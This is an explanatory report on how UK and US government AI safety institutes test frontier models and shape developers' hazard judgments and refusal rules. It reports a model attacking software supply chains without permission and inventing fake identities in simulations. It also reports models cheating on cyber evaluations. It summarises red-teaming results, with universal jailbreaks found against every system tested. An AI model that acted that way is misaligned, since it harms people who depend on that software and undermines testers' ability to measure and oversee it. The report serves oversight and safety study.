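# Do government safety institutes lend public authority to AI developers' judgments about dangerous uses?

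## What are hazard judgments, and which public bodies take part in them?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models that can help a chemist plan an experiment or an engineer find a flaw in a network. The same abilities can help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. In the United Kingdom and the United States, developers make most of the decisions about how dangerous a new model is, what it must refuse, and who may use it. These decisions are hazard judgments. Since late 2023, public bodies in both countries have taken part in them, mainly through pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it. The two bodies that specialise in this work are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

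### The parts of a hazard judgment

Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a convenient example because the company published its reasons. It had to rate how dangerous the model was, decide what the model would refuse, and choose who would get access.

Anthropic based the rating on its safety framework, a policy that it wrote and published itself. The framework names dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits Anthropic to stronger protections once a model crosses one. The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It could not rule it out for Opus 4, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution, without concluding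 that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released the same day, kept the ordinary protections. Because the tests left room for doubt, the rating depended partly on Anthropic's judgment about which way to err.

Anthropic wanted the stricter protections to block only extended help with making such weapons, so that the model would still answer the many questions about biology and chemistry that students, doctors and researchers ask. Anthropic decided where to draw the line between the two, which is a matter on which experts can disagree.

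Anthropic sold access to Opus 4 to the general public but did not release the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone run a copy. It also provided for exemptions from some of the filters for vetted customers with legitimate scientific work. A developer can restrict access much more by giving a powerful model first to trusted partners, meaning organisations that the developer or a government has chosen to use the model before the public can.

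The three decisions depend on one another. A developer may still sell a model with a high danger rating to the general public if its protections are good, and may still release a model with poor protections to a few trusted partners. A government body that influences one decision will therefore tend to shift the others, even if it has no view on them.

Other developers have similar frameworks. The 2025 version of OpenAI's distinguishes "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, from "Critical" capability, which could create new ones. Google DeepMind has its own list of "critical capability levels". The companies write these documents, judge whether their models meet the thresholds, and revise the thresholds when they see fit. Britain has no public standard for these thresholds. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails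 for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, with the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds at the top.

### Safeguards

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers usually layer several. They train the model itself to decline certain requests. They add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block whatever looks dangerous. They also monitor use over time, so they can close the account of someone whose questions form a worrying pattern.

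A classifier can let a dangerous request through, or it can block a harmless one, which is a false positive. Reducing one kind of mistake generally produces more of the other. In tests that Anthropic's researchers reported early in 2025, 86 per cent of attempts to get round the safeguards worked on a model without classifiers, against 4.4 per cent on a model with them. The guarded model also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, or roughly four more requests in every thousand. These extra refusals are few on average, but they probably do not fall evenly. Someone who uses the model to plan dinners will never notice them, while a virologist may run into them every week. An engineer may well end up deciding how many blocked virologists are worth one blocked poisoner, although that is not a technical question.

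A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Testers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for a whole class of dangerous requests. Building a weapon takes many steps, so one forbidden answer obtained by luck leaves most of the work undone. Testers worry more about a universal jailbreak because it lets a person keep getting answers at each step.

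### UK AISI

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched UK AISI on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a four-month-old government team, and kept the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The government created it without an Act of Parliament, announced it in a press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and set out the institute's remit in a policy paper.

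That paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The department gave two reasons for creating a public body. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, where no outsider could verify the results. The department also argued that only governments can properly evaluate risks to national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. The second reason is hard to dispute for nuclear weapons, but the need for secrecy means that the public cannot check these tests either.

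The department also said that the institute was "not a regulator", that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report*. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department that had housed it and moved the institute to the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that its home would be the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new unit that also contains 10 Downing Street. In November the institute's directors published a letter to Burnham on its website (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to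 Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is well funded by the standards of its field. It had just over 30 researchers in the spring of 2024. By mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year, with priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million, partly for developing technical standards. The staff matter as much as the money, because a government that cannot test a model has to take the developer's word for what the model can do. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made a similar point in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), recalling that early factory laws achieved little until 1833, when Britain created an inspectorate to enforce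 them, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison is imperfect because the inspectors had a law to enforce and UK AISI does not.

### CAISI and the American security agencies

The US AI Safety Institute began at almost the same time. It followed from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and was housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST is a measurement laboratory more than a century old, better known for reference standards than for enforcement. Congress allowed up to $10 million for setting up the institute in 2024, much less than the British budget. In June 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept it within NIST.

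NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first formal agreements with developers on 29 August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to receive their major new models before and after public release, and to do joint research with them on how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart, so a developer that dealt with one government's testers could expect to hear from the other's as well.

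CAISI is a civilian body, and the American government keeps much of its knowledge of weapons and hacking in other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most secret networks, contributes expertise in how skilled attackers work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian departments and the operators of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure protect their computers. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, can tell dangerous nuclear questions from textbook ones and has helped Anthropic build a classifier that does so. The White House cyber office (the Office of the National Cyber Director) advises the president and coordinates cyber policy across these agencies.

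### Measuring, advising, asking and ordering

"Government involvement" can mean at least four things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Measuring means finding out what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament of UK AISI's measurement that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Such a finding does not determine how a developer responds, which might be with tighter safeguards, a smaller launch, or no change.

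Advising goes further, since the public body also suggests what to do. Computer Weekly quoted Narayan describing the British practice as working directly with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". The developer can ignore the advice, but when a company fixes a weakness that a government tester reported, the fix changes what users everywhere can get from the model. Those users will rarely learn that a government was involved.

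A government request is harder to classify than a command. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts from press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days. On this account the White House did not order the companies to comply, but a company may have strong reasons to agree when the government asking buys its products, can regulate it and can create other difficulties for it. The request concerned which government would examine the models first, not how dangerous any model was or what a model should refuse.

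Ordering requires the legal power to permit or forbid a release. A test result, however alarming, does neither. UK AISI cannot order anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power even to make a company hand over a model, and the Commons committee included the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among the ten gaps it identified. The American government has come closer to ordering, having restricted models in June 2026 that had already been through testing.

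The four can also affect one another. A company is likely to reply faster to advice from an agency whose government might follow it with a request or an order than to the same advice from a research institute that has no power over the company.

### Why developers cite the institutes

Neither institute has a mandate to approve models, even for its own country. The British institute disclaimed responsibility for releases in its founding paper, and the American one agreed only to collaborative research. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it reported in the system card, which describes the model and its testing, that both institutes had tested the model for catastrophic risks before launch. Anthropic did not write that either had approved it. But developers use system cards to show that they have been careful, and naming two governments' institutes gives the card some credibility with readers who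 cannot repeat the tests.

At first, UK AISI borrowed authority from AI developers rather than lending it to them. The press release that launched it included praise from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies whose models it would test, and Hogarth called the support of governments and companies "an important validation" of its work. The same release promised that developers would no longer be "marking their own homework". That was half true, because someone else now examines the developers' work, but the developers still make the final judgment.

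The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a public body and a company assess a model differently. It argued that a government answerable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. That would give British voters a say, but it would do less for a biologist in Nairobi whose question a classifier has blocked. A company in San Francisco set the rule, perhaps after advice from officials in London and Washington, and the biologist cannot vote in Britain or the United States.

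## What do the institutes test, and what do their results certify?

Officials who advise a developer need to know what its model can do. In October 2024, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Newer models have since overtaken Sonnet, but the test is still a useful example because the institutes published their method along with their scores. They did not present the results as a certificate that the model was safe.

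### Agreement and access

Testing depends on the developer handing over a model, so it begins with an agreement. US AISI had signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI two months before the Sonnet test. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, which MeriTalk summarized as Trump administration priorities. The terms of testing can therefore change with the government. One stated purpose of the new agreements, helping officials understand "the state of international AI competition", is separate from determining whether a model is dangerous.

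NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased. It did not list the models or give the results. The total shows that the testing is routine, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether any developer acted on the findings.

The testers then need a suitable version of the model. If the ordinary version refuses a question about a pathogen, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute therefore asked for a version trained only to be helpful, alongside the public version. It also wanted to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other parts of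 the American government can take part in the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use knowledge about weapons that they could not include in a public test.

Institutes often have little time to test a model. In 2024 UK AISI described a three-tier testing system, which it called a work in progress. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand. A large jump in ability leads to several weeks of work by outside experts, sometimes including experiments with human volunteers. To save time, the institute designs its tests and drafts the report before the model arrives, leaving gaps for the results. Developers do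 not always allow enough time for this process. UK AISI ran its hardest hacking test on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November.

### What the model can do

Both institutes tested Sonnet largely as an agent. A program gave the model a task and software tools. The model proposed a step, and the program carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result. This cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. Staff first tried the tests on practice tasks to fix faults that might make the model look weaker than it was. They compared Sonnet with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models already on the market. The scores below come from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

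| Tester | Task | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI | 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK AISI | Apprentice-level tasks from a set of 47 hacking challenges | 36% | 29% |
| US AISI | Improving machine-learning models, where 100% matches the best human improvement | 57% | 48% |
| UK AISI | Software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK AISI | General reasoning | 47% | 35% |

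In the first row, Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the model it was compared with solved 14. With 40 challenges, the standard error of such a score is about seven percentage points, so a difference of one challenge is very weak evidence of which model is better at hacking. The institutes warned that the smaller differences might fall within the margins of error.

US AISI tested Sonnet on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. Sonnet did much worse than human experts on most of them, but with specialist software it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A rating based on the first test would have missed an ability that the same model has when a user gives it the right tools. UK AISI withheld its biology findings.

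The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent. The best model in 2025 beat that baseline by about 60 per cent, which works out at a score of roughly 61 per cent.

A model that scores well on questions may not help people carry out a task, so UK AISI also asked non-experts to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, for a virology procedure. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds ratios sound larger than the underlying differences in probability. If, hypothetically, 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded,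 a ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 54 per cent of the other group had, which is still a large difference. A feasible protocol still has to be carried out, but UK AISI also reported that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

In cybersecurity, the best models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from less than 9 per cent in late 2023. In 2025 UK AISI tested the first model to complete any tasks that require an expert with ten years' experience. Models still struggled with longer attacks. On a simulated network with nine stages, they were getting better at the easiest of the first three stages but mostly failed the other two.

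These scores probably understate what the models could do. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model, but not the model itself, and its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. Attackers with months to work might find further improvements. Scores can also be too high. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. A model that reaches the answer through a flaw in the test may lack the skill the testers wanted to measure.

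### Whether the safeguards hold

US AISI tested Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks that were already public, and most of them worked. UK AISI added some of its own and routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other developers' models had similar weaknesses.

By the time of the Trends Report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, though the effort needed had changed a great deal. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a public method. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, so the extra protection may well stop most people who try. It would not stop a patient expert, and once an expert has a universal jailbreak, the model answers almost as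 accurately as one without safeguards.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributed the differences mostly to how much effort companies had put into their defences and which models they chose to protect.

The institute counts an attack as successful when it draws out answers that violate the company's policy. The test therefore measures how well the company enforces its policy, without assessing the policy itself. A model that refused every question about viruses would do very well on such a test but would be useless to a virologist. In 2024 the two institutes acknowledged that what counts as a harmful request "is often subjective", and that approaches differ between companies and between countries, including Britain and the United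 States. Separately from these tests, officials sometimes advise on what a policy should prohibit, notably in biology.

### Feedback, release and publication

The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released Sonnet on 22 October 2024, but the decision to release was Anthropic's. That decision was not necessarily reckless, because a jailbreak matters less when the model can do little harm, and Anthropic had not yet rated any of its models as needing its stricter protections. The institutes had examined a pre-release version, so Anthropic may also have changed something after the test.

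An institute's feedback can change a product without stopping it. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes UK AISI sending OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes or to changes in OpenAI's policies or classifiers. OpenAI also measured improvements to its monitoring against universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. This feedback may be the most useful thing the institutes provide, but it happens almost entirely in private, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the remaining reports were or why they did not lead to changes.

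The institutes published the Sonnet results on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the public began using the model. Published results can also omit what a customer would most want to know. UK AISI's Trends Report does not name the model that an expert broke in 10 minutes or the one that took seven hours. The institute said it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. That may help keep developers cooperative, but a hospital choosing between two suppliers learns only that one might be much worse.

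UK AISI does publish unflattering results about named models. On 28 September 2026 it reported on simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission, tampering with programs that other people rely on. The model did so in 29.2 per cent of the simulations and invented fake identities in the process, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The attacks affected no real systems. OpenAI's system card for the model is dated 3 September, so here too the detailed public finding came weeks after the developer's own account.

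### When an institute agrees with a company's rating

In December 2026 UK AISI came closer to endorsing a hazard judgment when it reported that its results supported OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

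UK AISI's evidence, which bears on the second definition, came from Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated network where a model can attempt a whole attack. The range imitates the computers of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's public authority on cyber security, reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the institute had planted a weak route for the model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the institute planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own way in.

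GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and a fault in the testing equipment cut short a twelfth. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, at "High", failed every time. The test therefore divided the models the same way OpenAI's ratings did, though UK AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

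The range was easier to attack than a real company's network in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) fully describes the limits that UK AISI set out. Automatic defences were running, but no security team was watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, as if they already had a foothold. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no real users, which leaves an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. UK AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could probably do more than this test required.

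Outside testers reached different conclusions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a private evaluator's report from September, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. UK AISI later got the opposite result with the same model, but the two used different targets and may not have meant the same thing by "hardened". A success is stronger evidence of what the model can do than a failure, since a failure may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. It is less clear whether a network with no defenders on duty, and a mistake in its setup, is hardened enough to meet OpenAI's definition. UK AISI's conclusion that it was good enough to support the rating is reasonable, but it is a matter of judgment.

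UK AISI agreed with OpenAI that the models fit the definition of "Critical", but OpenAI wrote that definition, and the finding does not show that it put the threshold in the right place. The test also did not cover what the model refuses or who can use it. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the cyber safeguards switched off and wrote in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for security specialists it had approved. A person could accept all the Zero Energy results and still think that OpenAI should have withheld the model or restricted it less.

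In this case OpenAI had already rated its own model as highly dangerous, so if UK AISI was wrong to agree, the likely result is some unnecessary caution. A mistake would be more serious for the public if an institute agreed with a company that a model was harmless. That finding would also be harder to support, as the statistics of safeguard testing show most clearly.

### The institutes' disclaimers and the developers' system cards

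UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that the science was "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function". In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a few kinds of ability over a limited period, and an updated version might behave differently. They also expected real users to find further ways to improve the model's performance and get round its safeguards.

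In system cards, by contrast, developers make their case for a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names UK AISI in two section headings, one on the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) and the other on how well people can monitor its reasoning. A separate chapter covers OpenAI's assessment of dangerous capabilities, which the company calls preparedness. This layout makes the institute visible in the document without making it responsible for the company's ratings.

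OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Evaluations used to inform the assessment of Critical cybersecurity capabilities". "Inform" is accurate, because OpenAI made the assessment. OpenAI published its rating two weeks before UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, so readers at first had the company's conclusion without the institute's detailed account of its test.

The difference in purpose is clearest in tests of safeguards. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol and cited "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" among its evidence. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. This large improvement is compatible with UK AISI having broken every system it had tested up to late 2025,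 because OpenAI's figure measures how often the model resists a given set of attacks, while UK AISI measures how long an expert needs to find an attack that works. A model could resist nearly all the attacks in a given set and still fail against a new method that an expert finds in an afternoon. A customer who reads only that outsiders tested the model and that it is much more robust than the last one could easily be more confident in it than the testers are.

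### What a clean result would prove

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, testers make 300 independent attempts to find a universal jailbreak for a model, and all fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Statisticians conventionally look for the largest *p* that keeps this probability at 5 per cent or more. Setting (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of just under 0.01. The rule of three approximates this by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, and 3/300 is 1 per cent. The testers could then say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

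Even if that calculation is right, 1 per cent per attempt is not very low, because an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 70 tries. One success may also be enough, since whoever finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it or pass it to others until the developer notices.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Suppose the 300 attempts came from ten testers who each tried 30 variations on one idea. If the variations on an idea always succeed or fail together, the testers have really made only ten independent attempts, and the same calculation allows a success rate of up to 26 per cent. Real attempts will usually fall between full independence and this extreme, because testers read the same papers and learn from one another. Counting attempts therefore overstates the evidence unless somebody also works out how different the attempts were.

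Attackers also adapt. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but attackers learn something about a model's defences when it refuses, so their next attempt may be more likely to succeed. Some will use methods that did not exist during the test. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A test result from January would have been little help in predicting how well a model would resist that technique. The hours of expert effort in the Trends Report are therefore probably a better guide than a success rate, although the sample is small, with two models and one expert attack on each.

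These problems affect positive findings less. One successful attack proves that an attack is possible, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply, by the same method, a success rate of at least 78 per cent on that range. The institutes are therefore much better able to show that a model is dangerous, or that a safeguard is weak, than to show the opposite.

A developer can't determine how much risk to accept from test results alone, however many attempts the testers make. Even if the true success rate were exactly 1 per cent, the case for release would depend on how many people would try, how much harm one of them could do, and what everyone else would lose if the developer held the model back or made it refuse more. People who agreed on all the measurements could still disagree about whether to release the model. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that release decisions should be based on clearly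 defined thresholds for unacceptable risk, that governments had a significant role in setting them, and that it had begun work on the capability thresholds itself. Britain still has no public standard of this kind, so each developer decides whether its own model's success rate is low enough.

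## How does official advice shape what models refuse in biology, chemistry and nuclear science?

A developer must decide which requests its safeguards should stop before it can measure how often they fail. For weapons, governments hold some of the knowledge needed for this decision. An American nuclear agency used that knowledge to help Anthropic define what one of its safety classifiers should detect. In biology, as far as is publicly known, officials have mostly tested rules that the companies had already written.

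### What governments know that companies do not

The gap between what governments and AI developers know is widest for nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret from the moment anyone produces it, and only people with a security clearance and an official need may see it. An Anthropic engineer without clearance cannot compare Claude's answers with real weapon designs, so may be unable to tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. Governments also employ many of the specialists. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, has cited the Energy Department's "unique data", computing power and workforce as reasons for the department's laboratories to help evaluate leading AI models.

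Biology and chemistry are more open than nuclear science. Scientists publish much of the relevant biology in journals, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty, publicly lists the chemicals it controls. The secrets that matter in these fields are more often about which states run weapons programmes, what they have tried, and which institutes work for them. Such intelligence can help a developer identify whom to worry about, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model should answer a particular question about a virus, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may ask the same question.

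### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it for weapons work. According to Axios's *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the tests took place in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model. This let officials who knew nuclear secrets judge Claude's answers without revealing those secrets to the company.

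After a year of testing, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave Anthropic a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials had prepared the list at a low enough secrecy level to share with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build a classifier. The company announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, the day Axios published *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

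NNSA and Anthropic could not test the classifier on real material, because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and they repeated the cycle.

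The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. The absence of false positives offers limited reassurance because harmless prompts were a minority of the set. Every error was a missed weapons prompt, so the 5.2 per cent of weapons prompts that the classifier missed must equal 3.8 per cent of all prompts, which means that weapons prompts made up about 73 per cent of the set. In a set of 300, about 80 prompts would then have been harmless. By the rule of three, no errors in 80 attempts is compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly 4 per cent.

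Even a much lower false-positive rate can matter when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 100,000 conversations about nuclear topics are dangerous, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes.

The classifier produced some false positives when Anthropic tried it on a share of real traffic. It flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by events in the Middle East. Anthropic found that these were harmless after using another tool to summarise several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic described it as an experimental addition that monitors traffic, so a flag did not necessarily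 mean that Claude refused to answer.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had a large influence on what the classifier flags, since it supplied the indicators and example prompts and then confirmed the labels. Anthropic chose to build the classifier, and decided how much traffic to run it on and what to do about flagged conversations. It published the error rates and an outline of the process, but not the indicators or the test prompts. It also said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. Developers across the industry could therefore adopt NNSA's view of which questions are worrying without any law requiring them to.

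NNSA's double role also means that the 94.8 per cent detection rate measures how well the classifier reproduced NNSA's own distinctions. A list that was too broad, or that left out an important route to a weapon, could have produced the same score.

### Official tests of company rules in biology

When officials tested biology safeguards in 2025, they looked for ways around rules that the companies had written. In May, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies" (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). OpenAI gave the institute its internal guidance on biological misuse, unreleased versions of its safeguards, and models with some protections removed. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations.

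OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and the August launch of GPT-5. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI retrained parts of its classifiers and corrected product settings that had let harmful material through unchecked. By the end, an attacker needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal jailbreak and would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account. CAISI had evaluated OpenAI's models on chemistry and biology for more than a year, but the new work with CAISI that OpenAI described concerned ChatGPT Agent's security against hackers.

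Both institutes tested Anthropic's classifiers, including those on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them detailed content policies, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. Anthropic fixed several weaknesses that the testers found. After they found one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards, because blocking that attack alone would have left similar ones open. Officials also identified places where Anthropic's assumptions about threats might need more evidence. This is closer to advice on what is dangerous, but Anthropic gave no example of an assumption it had changed.

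Neither company reported that officials had changed the definition of a prohibited request. OpenAI described fixing how it enforced its policy, which does not change the policy itself. Such fixes can still make a classifier block more harmless requests, and neither company reported whether this had happened.

The institutes published very little about this work themselves. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) are a few paragraphs each and refer readers to the companies' posts for details. Even UK AISI's view that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger appeared in OpenAI's post. The institutes probably would not have recommended posts that misrepresented them, but companies choose what to include, and readers have no full official account to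 compare with the posts.

OpenAI has also consulted officials on biology. Its post on preparing for future AI capabilities in biology listed CAISI and UK AISI as government partners and mentioned a study with Los Alamos of how AI might be used in laboratories. OpenAI named the same three public bodies when it announced Rosalind Biodefense, a project to strengthen defences against biological threats. Biologists with master's degrees and doctorates also helped write and check OpenAI's test data. However, OpenAI's biodefence plan makes the company responsible for building the routes by which trusted institutions get access, and its own Preparedness Framework guides its evaluations and safeguards. The lists of partners are evidence that officials took part, but only weak evidence that they agreed with the limits OpenAI set.

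### Fable 5 and the cost of a broad rule

Anthropic made a much larger change to its biology rules in August 2026, apparently with less official help. On 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, open only to trusted partners. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. A company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination. Outside contributors to the biology tests included the consultancy Deloitte and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics.

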